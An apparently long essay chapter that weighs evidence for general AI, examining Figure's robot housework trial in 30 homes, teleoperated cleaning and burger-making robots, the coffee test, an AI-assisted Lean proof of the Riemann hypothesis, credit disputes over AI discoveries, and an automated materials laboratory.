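In September 2026 the humanoid robot company Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in its robots to do housework. The robots had never been in these homes and had no remote operator, so the trial is a useful indication of how close robots are to passing the coffee test, although it did not include making coffee.

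### Housework in 30 rented homes

Figure's founder, Brett Adcock (2026), announced that the robots were "doing tasks without any new training." But only the homes and the objects were new. Figure had already trained the robots to do these chores, using data from other places (腾讯科技, *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*).

The robots ran Helix 2.5, a neural network trained first on Index, Figure's large dataset of human behavior, and then on examples of each chore. For comparison, Figure tested a version trained on the same chore examples but not on Index. The results below come from a post on a Korean developers' forum by 박정환 (2026), *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*.

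| Chore | What counted as success | Successes with Index | Successes without Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Two pillows and both corners of the duvet at the head of the bed, with the duvet spread out | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
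| All three | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure's announcement gives the last figure as 9%, and most news reports repeat it, although 35 out of 420 is closer to 8%.

A robot that folded four towels but left one out of the basket got no credit. It had three minutes for each towel and one minute for each toy. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial counted as a failure and ended. Before each trial, staff scattered the toys, crumpled the towels and messed up the bedding, without trying to reproduce a fixed arrangement.

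The robots got no partial credit, so their success rates on individual steps were higher than their totals. If each towel had the same independent chance of success, a 62% chance of finishing all four means about 89% for each one, since $0.89^4 \approx 0.63$. By the same reasoning, 40% for a living room with 14 toys means about 94% per toy.

Rivals were unimpressed, according to *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园). Tony Zhao, the head of Sunday Robotics, replied that useful work takes reliability as well as generalization, and Figure's robots had failed 183 times. Sunday had reported that its system folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. GeekPark cautions that each of Sunday's attempts involved one garment, whereas each of Figure's involved four towels. But a robot with Sunday's success rate would fold four garments in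 a row about 96% of the time, so the difference in counting explains little of the gap. Differences in the garments and the surroundings might explain more.

Nikolai Ensslen, who is also developing humanoid robots, went further and said the results were evidence that learning by imitation doesn't generalize, because a system that generalized would work in a new place every time. That seems too strong, since people generalize and still make mistakes. To find out how many of the failures came from unfamiliar surroundings, one would need to know how often the same robot fails in a home it has trained in.

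According to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), Figure's previous model, Helix 02, did about as well at the single site where it had trained as Helix 2.5 did in the 30 new homes. This suggests that many of the 183 failures came from ordinary clumsiness and would also have happened in a familiar bedroom. The models differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is the closest available.

The robots had a lot of indirect experience. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* that Figure pays people to film themselves doing chores such as folding laundry. Index grows by about 35 minutes of human experience every second, or about 50,000 hours a day. 爱范儿 reports that none of the test chores made up more than 1.9% of the Index data, but 1.9% of a single day's growth is nearly 1,000 hours. A 10-year-old can learn to make a bed from much less, which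 matters if intelligence is efficiency in learning, as Chollet argued.

Figure expects more data to bring more skill. It trained models on four amounts of Index data, each double the last, and each doubling reduced the error in predicting the robot's next movement. The first three results predicted the fourth almost exactly. But a model that predicts movements better won't necessarily finish more chores. Figure compared success in real homes under only two conditions, with and without Index, which is too few to estimate how much data it would take to raise the success rate from 56% to 90%.

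Figure designed, ran and scored the trial itself, and the news reports rely on its numbers. 爱范儿 describes the evaluation as blind, which could stop staff from favoring one version of the network over the other. But Figure chose the homes, and the writer for 极客公园 thought they looked like 30 well-lit show homes. Figure reports successes in all 30, but this adds little information beyond the overall success rate, because with an average of 14 trials per home, even a robot that succeeded only 30% of the time would probably have succeeded at least once in each. Figure did publish 183 failures, which a company that only wanted to impress people would be unlikely to do.

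### Figure's trial and the coffee test

| Coffee test (Hall's protocol) | Figure's trial |
|---|---|
| An ordinary home that is new to the robot | Met, though Figure chose the homes and staff set up each trial |
| Knock, explain the visit and enter only if invited | Not tested |
| Deal with a householder who knows nothing special about robots | Not tested |
| Find the kitchen without bumping into people, furniture or pets | Partly tested: the robots moved around furniture, but didn't have to find a kitchen |
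| Use the supplies and equipment in the home | Partly met: the sofas, beds and work surfaces belonged to the homes, but Figure supplied the toys, towels and bedding |
| Ask questions and suit the householder's taste | Not tested |
| Work out how to use an unfamiliar coffee maker | Not tested |
| Cope with missing or incomplete equipment | Not tested |
| Pour a drink and carry a full cup to another room | Not tested |
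| Get no physical help | Mostly met: stepping in for safety counted as a failure, but in one film a person holds out the basket |
| Succeed in the vast majority of homes | Not met: 56% of trials succeeded |

Most of the untested requirements call for common sense. Figure's robots didn't have to find out what anyone wanted, look in cupboards or understand a machine. They did correct some of their own mistakes. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a film in which a robot fails to pick up the last object, then tries again from another angle. Robots also stepped back when they were badly placed, and walked around the bed to reach the other side.

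Figure used a separately trained version of Helix 2.5 for each chore, such as making beds or folding towels. To pass the coffee test, a robot would have to combine many skills in one visit and decide for itself when to use each.

Helix 2.5 also lacks a source of general knowledge that its predecessor had. Figure built Helix 02 on a model already trained on images and text, but it trained Helix 2.5 from scratch on Index before adding the chores. Helix 2.5 can work in a stranger's bedroom but presumably lacks knowledge of unrelated subjects such as tax forms, so it is rather like the imaginary robot that makes coffee and does little else.

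Helix 2.5's results are very weak evidence of AGI, because the system is clearly not an AGI. They also weaken the case for treating the coffee test as sufficient. Helix 2.5 copes with unfamiliar homes more than half the time, and that case rested partly on the claim that only a general intelligence could do so.

### Robot cleaners with human pilots

Tau Robotics, a San Francisco startup, sends humanoid robots to clean customers' homes. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reported in August 2026 that the service cost $30 an hour and was part of a pilot program open to 1,000 households. The robots vacuum, clean kitchen counters and take out the trash. In October, Nathan Frandino of Reuters wrote in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* that the company was betting humanoids might succeed in cluttered, unpredictable homes, where automation had struggled.

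For now, humans supply much of the robots' intelligence. *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) reports that a person operates each robot from a central location with help from AI. For jobs such as making beds and folding laundry, the operator performs the movements and the robot copies them. Tau's cofounder Cornelia Weinzierl says the robot can already vacuum and mop without human help.

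Tau is open about the pilots and about why the service is cheap. MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) explains that, in exchange for the low price, Tau gets recordings to train future robots, which could eventually learn the pilots' skills.

Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes what happened when a reporter for MIT Technology Review booked a cleaning from Tau without at first mentioning being a journalist. The omission made it harder for Tau to arrange special treatment. On the first visit, the robot struggled on the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Weinzierl blamed the stalls on heat, which had shut down the pilot's control equipment. Tau didn't charge for the visit and offered another. The second visit went better, although the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over.

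Few laboratory experiments would have included the stairs or the overheated equipment, because nobody would have thought of them. Paying customers also judge the work by their own standards. An experimenter might record that the robot cleaned the sink, but a customer would also care that it left the tap dripping.

The customer of a paid service sees a clean counter but can't tell which movements came from the pilot and which from the software. Tau told MIT Technology Review that it had completed a couple of hundred cleanings, but that total doesn't measure how often a robot got stuck or a pilot had to intervene. Tau also selects its customers from applicants, and customers can keep robots out of some rooms. Before the robots arrived, the MarketWatch reporter closed off the bedroom and bathroom, put away the mail and taped paper over personal photos. The reporter did this for privacy, but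 it also left the robots with fewer rooms and less clutter.

Tau's service does provide good evidence about hardware. The pilots have shown that a slow robot with 3D-printed claws can clean an apartment fairly well when a person does most of the thinking. If the same robot cleans badly without a pilot, its hardware is unlikely to be the reason.

### How to read a burger video

On November 16, 2026, Tau's other founder, Alexander Koch, posted a video of a robot making him a burger. *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger* (Edwards, 2026) describes the robot unpacking bags, preparing the ingredients, cooking, assembling the burger and tidying up. The video is uncut and plays at four times normal speed.

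An uncut take rules out some tricks that editing allows, such as putting a dropped bun back on the plate between shots or joining the best moments of 20 attempts. If the take is really continuous, the robot did the whole sequence at least once.

It may still have failed many times before that, so viewers also need to know the number of attempts. Figure did better by publishing its counts along with about four hours of film. In the film that 智东西 describes, folding four towels takes more than five minutes. If that is typical, the 87 successful towel trials alone lasted over seven hours, so four hours of film could not show them all in full at normal speed.

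Viewers can correct for sped-up footage more easily when the filmmaker states the speed, as Koch did. One minute of the burger video covers four minutes in the kitchen, so a ten-second pause lasts two and a half seconds on screen. At that speed, a robot that hesitates before every movement can look fluent.

Rehearsal is harder to detect. A robot that has made the same burger in the same kitchen 50 times may depend on the pan being in the same place. The video would be more impressive if the robot had never seen the kitchen, or if a visitor had chosen the meal that day. Someone may also have made the task easier by clearing the counter, opening the packets or choosing a pan that suits the robot's hand. The robot in Koch's video did have to unpack the bags.

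The biggest question is how much a human controlled the robot. Koch explained that a remote operator guides its AI "at different levels," which could mean that the operator picks the next step and the software does the rest, or that the operator guides each squeeze of the gripper. The video is evidence of good motor control by the software in the first case, but mostly of good hardware and a patient operator in the second. Edwards also concludes that the video does not show that the robot could plan and cook a meal alone.

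In January 2024, Elon Musk posted a video of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, folding a shirt. An operator's hand appears briefly at the edge of the picture, and Musk added in a follow-up that the robot could not yet do this autonomously. That October, Optimus robots mingled with guests and served drinks at a Tesla event. It emerged afterward that people had controlled some of the robots' actions, so many guests probably overestimated what the software could do.

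For a viewer judging whether a robot is an AGI, a remote operator matters more than the other problems. A selected take or a prepared kitchen makes success easier, but the robot still needs some skill. If an operator makes every decision, a robot with no intelligence could make the burger.

### Months on a factory floor

Factories provide longer records than homes. Figure's earlier robot, Figure 02, worked ten-hour shifts at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, over 11 months and loaded more than 90,000 parts, according to Sacra's *Figure's Deployment Data Flywheel*. Figure used what it learned about the reliability of the robot's forearm and wrist electronics in its next model. Such wear may take months to show, so a single afternoon in each of 30 homes could easily miss it.

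A robot that succeeds more often in a factory than Figure's robots did in homes isn't necessarily more intelligent. Bernard (2026) points out in *Ce robot a fait le ménage dans des dizaines de maison* that industrial robots usually work in controlled conditions, where people have specified where things are and how the robot should move. A humanoid on a production line may have more freedom, but it doesn't have to deal with a different building each day. Factory work therefore largely leaves out what Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) calls the biggest challenge in robotics, which is doing even a simple task correctly in a new setting or with new objects.

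A high success rate can also be less impressive in practice than it sounds. A robot that handled 1,000 parts in a shift with a 95% success rate would fail with 50, and someone would have to deal with those. A total such as 90,000 parts loaded shows that the robot kept working, but a factory manager would also want to know how many parts it dropped and how often a person had to help.

### Has a robot passed the coffee test?

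No robot described so far has passed Hall's version of the coffee test, and none of these trials was an attempt at it.

Robots and language models have done many parts of the test separately. ELLMER made coffee after a vague request, but in a laboratory. Language models have guided people through making coffee in kitchens the models had never seen, with mixed results. Helix 2.5 worked alone in unfamiliar homes but made no drinks, and Tau's robot cooked a meal with an operator's help. To pass, one robot would have to combine these abilities in a single visit and deal with the householder.

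Some robot may well have made a drinkable cup of coffee in a stranger's home, which might count as a pass under the short version of the test. Hall's standard was success in the vast majority of homes, so a company that claimed to meet it would need to publish counts, as Figure did. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) concludes from Figure's results that a substantial gap remains between demonstrations and dependable household work. If a leading company's robots fail 44% of the time at chores they have trained for, it seems unlikely that any robot could meet Hall's standard as of December 2026.

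Reliability explains part of the gap. Suppose a visit has ten steps, such as finding the kitchen, identifying the coffee and carrying the cup, and the robot has a 94% chance of completing each one, about Helix 2.5's estimated rate for a single toy. It would complete all ten in about 54% of homes. To succeed in 90% of homes, it would need about 99% on every step, including steps that no robot described here has tried, such as working out whether a stranger wants milk.

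## Mathematical proofs and laboratory findings as demonstrations

Household robots still fail at many of the chores they were trained to do, but AI systems have solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for more than a century. Researchers proposed tests of this kind well before any machine could pass them.

### An olympiad, a Nobel Prize and a theory of gravity

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest in which school students get six problems over two days. In 2019 Daniel Selsam, Leonardo de Moura, Kevin Buzzard and others proposed the IMO Grand Challenge, a challenge to build an AI that wins a gold medal. The AI would have to receive and answer the problems in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It would have the same time as the students, no internet access and no partial credit. Its makers would have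 to publish it before the contest so that they couldn't adapt it to that year's problems.

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. Neither result met the rules of the challenge, because the models wrote their proofs in English and the companies had not published the models. Most people treated the matter as settled anyway. The challenge was not a definition of AGI, and a gold medal is weaker evidence of general intelligence in a machine than in a teenager, for the reason Chollet gave about chess.

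The systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano first proposed the Nobel Turing Challenge in 2016. Its goal is to build, by 2050, an AI scientist that makes discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. As in a Turing test, the AI's work should be indistinguishable from that of the best human scientists, so that a prize committee might not realize the winner was a machine. Kitano expected such a system to work differently from people, by generating and checking enormous numbers of hypotheses instead of relying on hunches.

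Producing a prizewinning discovery has turned out to be a weaker test of general intelligence than it sounds. In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins and does little else. A narrow system can therefore produce a prizewinning result if people choose the problem, build the system for it and recognize the value of the answer. The harder part of Kitano's challenge is the requirement that the machine do all of this itself.

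Hassabis has suggested testing an AI's originality by training it only on what people knew by about 1911 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. The examiners already know the right answer, and the AI can't have copied it unless later material has leaked into the training data. Such leaks can be hard to rule out, since a scanned book from 1905 may have a preface from 1960.

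The wording of the question can also give away part of the answer. Asking the machine to describe gravity as the curvature of space and time reveals the main idea. Even "find a theory of gravity that fits with special relativity" is a big hint, because part of Einstein's achievement was seeing that this was the problem to work on. Einstein also had help with the geometry from a friend, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, so it would be unfair to insist that the machine work entirely alone.

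It would be impressive if an AI system discovered general relativity, but failing to do so would be very weak evidence against its general intelligence. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 failed to discover the theory, and they were all generally intelligent. Most generally intelligent people also never win a Nobel Prize or prove a famous theorem. Human-level AGI therefore can't require any of these achievements, which leaves the question of how much a success should count as evidence for it.

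### The Riemann hypothesis

The best case to examine is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on November 20, 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which begins as a simple sum:

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

Here $s$ is a complex number, and a standard method extends the function to values of $s$ where the sum does not converge. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which is easy to show. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

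These zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the hypothesis is true, a standard estimate of the number of primes up to $x$ is off by less than

$$\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

for all but small values of $x$. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula limits the error in the estimate to about 1.1 million. Because the hypothesis is now a theorem, so is this limit.

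Alpöge and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, also proved the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe, for example, how many primes end in 7. Instead of a paper, Alpöge posted a four-page note and the proof itself, which existed only as Lean code, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026). *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages.

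### Who did what

What people outside Anthropic know about the division of labor comes mostly from Alpöge's note, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had the idea of combining two quite different techniques that already worked together in a "toy setting," a simplified problem, and then found the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

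The note gives one example, which involves a version of the Riemann hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Mathematicians had proved this version long ago. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, requires showing that a certain set of points is not too large. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero many times over at each of those points, in the sense that $(x-3)^5$ is zero five times over at 3. A polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ zeros, counting repeats, so if each point accounts for $m$ of them, there can be at most $D/m$ points.

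This trick is hard to use with whole numbers because one detects repeated zeros by differentiating, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. An analogy with the toy setting led to the idea of replacing the repeats with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. Claude worked out how long the chain should be, suggesting about $\sqrt{X}$ links for a sum over numbers up to $X$, which Alpöge expected to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs." The note mentions tens of such moments.

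The account suggests that Alpöge chose the direction and that Claude supplied the labor and at least some of the surprising ideas. It comes from only one participant, who works for the company that sells Claude, but a mathematician seems to have little reason to give away credit for the most famous theorem in the field.

In August 2026, Anthropic described an earlier attempt in which Claude was simply asked to attack the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it found a different new result, offered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge's guidance may explain the different outcome in November, but other things had also changed. The timeline in Alpöge's note begins with OpenAI's October 6 announcement of a result connected with Stepanov's method, and Anthropic's models had probably improved.

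### What the proof checkers certified

Claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis appear every year, and Maier notes that almost all of them are wrong. Experts normally need months or years to check a long proof, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified one such proof in a day, using four criteria that Buzzard had published the week before.

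The first is that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. In this case, the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it long before anyone had a proof.

The code must also compile, and dozens of people confirmed that it does.

The theorem at the end of the code must also be the intended one. A definition somewhere in the 17 million lines could have changed so that "zeta function" meant something trivial. Volunteers therefore put the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

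Finally, the proof must not exploit a bug in Lean. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, examined an exported copy of the raw proof. Two of them have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

Individual mathematicians published their own logs. Sutherland recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the theorems rest on only three axioms, all standard in Lean. Michael Rubinstein ran the checks at the University of Waterloo and reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that an independent checker found no errors in any of the 1,484,729 declarations the theorems depend on.

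Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the proof, but no physical skill test can be checked this way. A film of a robot making a burger leaves viewers wondering about edits, rehearsals and hidden operators.

But rerunning the proof doesn't show where it came from, because the same 17 million lines would pass whether Alpöge had dictated every idea or Claude had worked alone. Similarly, a cup of coffee made by a robot is real whether or not the robot had a remote operator. Finding out how much Claude contributed would require the record of the conversations or, better still, an experiment. Anthropic could give the same model the problem with Alpöge's hints removed one at a time, or pair it with a less gifted mathematician, and see where it stops succeeding.

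A formal proof may not match the explanation that accompanies it. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the written proof published with it. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but no computer had checked the reasoning in the written version.

### How far the ability extends

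Gary Marcus, whose furniture test appeared earlier, sees no sign of AGI here. His first reason, given in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), is that an AGI would not have needed a human mathematician to guide the whole process.

It is too much to expect an AGI to prove the Riemann hypothesis without help. Doctoral students are generally intelligent, yet they need plenty of guidance on far easier problems. Alpöge's help means Claude deserves less credit for the proof than headlines suggested, but needing help with such a hard problem is no evidence that a system falls below human level.

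Marcus's better argument is that Claude had tools with no counterpart in medicine, business or robotics. It could use Lean, which can determine with certainty whether a step in a proof is valid, and Mathlib, which contains over two million lines of mathematics that people wrote over several years. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which was astonishing but led to very little else.

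The comparison with Deep Blue is unfair in one way, because Deep Blue could not draft a contract and people ask Claude to do so every day. Claude may not draft contracts as well as it does number theory, however. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

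Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a much more alarming conclusion in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. He called the hypothesis the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" that people had named most often in advance. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test," including improving AI.

Despite their tone, Yudkowsky and Marcus both think that the ability depends on having a reliable way to check the answer. They disagree about how many tasks have one. Making coffee is an awkward case for both of them because it is easy to tell whether a robot has succeeded, but each attempt takes minutes, uses up coffee and may break a jug. A model working in Lean can make thousands of mistakes in a morning at almost no cost. Fast, inexpensive checking may matter more than certainty. If so, success at mathematics is a poor guide to how soon machines will be good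 at housework.

The ability extends to more than one topic, at least within mathematics. Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the best-known open question in computer science, and had been an open problem since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

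It concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. For the table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, they are

$$\text{determinant} = ad - bc, \qquad \text{permanent} = ad + bc$$

The minus signs in the determinant allow shortcuts in larger tables. A computer can find the determinant of a 30-by-30 table in tens of thousands of steps, although the full formula has about $2.7 \times 10^{32}$ terms. According to the theorem, no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent, even though its formula looks simpler without minus signs. As the table grows, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent must eventually exceed any fixed power of the table's size.

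AI systems from two companies proved that VP ≠ VNP, in a field not closely related to prime numbers, so the Riemann proof was not just a lucky combination of model, method and mathematician. But both VP ≠ VNP proofs came with Lean versions, so they do not show how the models would perform where nothing like Lean exists.

### Disputes over credit

In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours using about 10,000 AI agents. The case shows how much can depend on a hint. But in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, Awan (2026) asks what counts as an AI discovery when human research came first, and some of the researchers in this case objected.

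According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Alpöge and says that OpenAI took up their method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool, but the company says that prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

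Suppose, for illustration, that there were 20 plausible lines of attack and the agents needed 88 hours to explore each one. Someone who knew which one worked could have saved them up to ten weeks. The agents would still have had to find the proof, which is an extraordinary feat, but a human would have chosen the direction. Only people at OpenAI can know how much of this applies here. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result of their own, also with a lot of help from AI.

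The field has not agreed on how to record such contributions. According to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026), OpenAI signs its papers as a company and Anthropic lists Claude as the author. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans. These conventions are of little use to someone trying to judge a machine, who needs to know what the humans and the machine each did, and when.

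### The medallists' objection

On September 11, Tao (2026) announced "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics," a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. The medallists accepted that AI could now solve important open problems. According to 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), they objected that companies use those problems as a benchmark, whereas for mathematicians a solution is only a tool for reaching understanding and a proxy for having reached it.

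Famous problems serve as landmarks in mathematics. In the past, people who solved one had usually found a new idea, which others then discussed and simplified until students could learn it. The medallists warned that if machines determine ever faster whether statements are true or false, they may do so without producing new ideas and may destroy the conditions in which ideas develop. They also complained that rushed announcements left no time to cite earlier work.

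An attempt at a proof can be worth more than its result, as the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers illustrates in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026). Gowers recalls trying at about age 11 to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. The attempt failed, but by writing down the differences between successive cubes, and then the differences between those, Gowers discovered that for $n$th powers this process always ends in a constant, $n!$.

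The word "proxy" in the declaration matters most for anyone using theorems to test for AGI. Solving a hard problem was good evidence of understanding while only people did it, because they had no way to solve it without understanding it. Once companies train models to solve problems, that link may weaken, as it did with typing errors in the Loebner Prize.

One reply is that if understanding is more than producing proofs, it must show in some other ability, and a machine can be tested on that ability. Turing made this point in 1950, when he wrote that an oral exam is used to find out whether a student really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion." A mathematician who understands a proof can say which step is crucial, explain what would go wrong without a given assumption, adapt the argument to a related problem and find a shorter version. If a machine did all this reliably,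 it would be hard to say what understanding it still lacked, unless the objection is really about consciousness.

The evidence on those performances is mixed so far. Five days after the Riemann announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the proof in about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. That looks like progress toward understanding, though some of the reduction may have come from removing repetition, which takes no insight into prime numbers. Rubinstein has been using Claude and two other AI systems to write a guide that people can read. Its second version had 265 pages and still relied on thirteen unproved assumptions, which readers have to take from the Lean code. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard's summary of the position, "we don't even know why the theorem is true."

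Two other replies appear in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians have always relied on theorems whose proofs they don't fully understand, and that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups is too long for any one person to absorb. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists that understanding matters most, but observes that universities have rewarded papers instead for decades. Doğan also questions the assumption that AI will become superb at proving theorems while its other mathematical abilities don't improve.

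Doğan's doubt seems reasonable, and the oral exam could settle it. Even if the medallists are wrong on that point, they could still be right about their main concern, because a machine's perfect understanding of a proof does nothing for mathematics as a human activity until some people understand the proof too.

### Ideas, plans and bench work

A brilliant scientific hypothesis can still be wrong, so someone has to plan and run an experiment that could refute it. Recent announcements of AI discoveries have mostly concerned forming hypotheses.

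OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's general-purpose models can design new proteins that bind to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Biologists usually use specialized AI models for this. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to all five targets. UA.News, summarizing a report in *Nature*, said about 11% of the designs bound.

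The 11% success rate is far above chance, since a random protein would almost never bind to a given target. RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, had a success rate of 19% on five targets in 2023, but the comparison is rough because the targets and the criteria for binding were different. For AGI, it is more interesting that models able to prove theorems and write software could design binding proteins at all. Specialized models still helped supply sequences and choose which candidates to test.

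After the proteins were designed, people or laboratory machines still had to make them and measure whether they bound. These measurements check a design much as Lean checks a mathematical proof, but each one takes time, materials and equipment, and a positive result can be false.

Anthropic's discovery involved even less physical work. In September 2026 the company said that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and found a new system of enzymes. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists use to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system did. The agents found it by recognizing an unusual pattern, but learning its function requires experiments on living cells or purified enzymes.

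The discovery may not have been new either. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, as calling it "essentially the same finding" as the Copenhagen team's unpublished work, which the team had shared with Claude. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't read them.

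Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The match could also be a coincidence, since two groups searching the same databases with similar questions will sometimes find the same thing. In that case Claude's result would have come second but would be just as good evidence of its ability. Heavy human guidance would weaken that evidence much more. Leaked data would ruin it because Claude could have already seen the result, which is also why the relativity test needs a cutoff date. Anthropic could help outsiders judge which explanation is right by publishing the agents' instructions and a full log of the search.

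### A laboratory that runs itself

Some laboratories have also automated the bench work. The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders of the kind used in batteries. Szymanski, Ceder and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2023.

The A-Lab starts with a list of compounds that calculations predict should be stable. Software trained on published papers proposes recipes for each one. Robot arms measure and mix the ingredients, heat them in a furnace, grind the result and put it in an X-ray machine. Another program then identifies the powder's contents from the X-ray pattern. If the target makes up less than half of the powder, the software uses the failed result to choose another recipe, and the cycle starts again.

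The A-Lab reportedly made 41 of its 58 target compounds (71%) in 17 days, but only 37% of the 355 recipes it tried produced their targets. Its first recipes, based on the literature, produced 35 of the 41 compounds. The other six came from revising recipes after a failure, the part of the cycle that most resembles scientific reasoning.

Other chemists, including Leeman, Palgrave and Schoop, reanalyzed the data in *PRX Energy* in 2024 and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They thought that the software had analyzed many of the X-ray patterns incorrectly. It had also treated each element as having its own positions in the crystal, but two elements often share positions at random. When the chemists allowed for this, many of the supposedly new compounds looked like known ones. Ceder's team acknowledged that a human expert could have analyzed the samples more carefully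 but maintained that the laboratory had done what it was meant to do.

The robot arms seem to have worked well, and the critics mostly objected to the interpretation. This is roughly the reverse of what Moravec's paradox would suggest, although the arms worked under easy conditions. Every container was the same shape and always in its place, and there were no disturbances such as pets.

The A-Lab completes a whole scientific cycle but can only make and identify powders, so a machine can run experiments from start to finish without being an AGI. A better test would let the machine choose the question and require independent chemists to confirm the answer before the result counted.

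### Whether mathematics and manipulation are separate evidence

Success in mathematics and success in handling objects have turned out to be poor predictors of each other. GPT-6 Astra did badly when it controlled humanlike hands, although it comes from a company whose models solve famous mathematical problems. Helix 2.5 can handle objects, but no one expects it to know basic mathematics, such as what a prime number is.

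AI's ability to do physical tasks and its ability to produce proofs or scientific findings have each advanced far without the other, although its housework is still unreliable. Either ability alone is therefore weak evidence of AGI, but testing both is more useful, as it is with any loosely related tests.

Mathematical and physical abilities are probably not fully independent, because general-purpose models now lead several robot benchmarks too. If companies continue to build both abilities on one model, performance at proving theorems and making beds will start to improve together, and each test will add less information to the other. The most informative physical tasks would then be those in which reasoning alone can't make up for poor dexterity or missing experience, with copying a strawberry cell by cell as the extreme example.

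## What forecasters and researchers have accepted as AGI

Anyone who asks forecasters when AGI will arrive has to specify what would count. These criteria, and the looser standards behind surveys and company announcements, are evidence of what people would accept as AGI, but they don't show what intelligence is.

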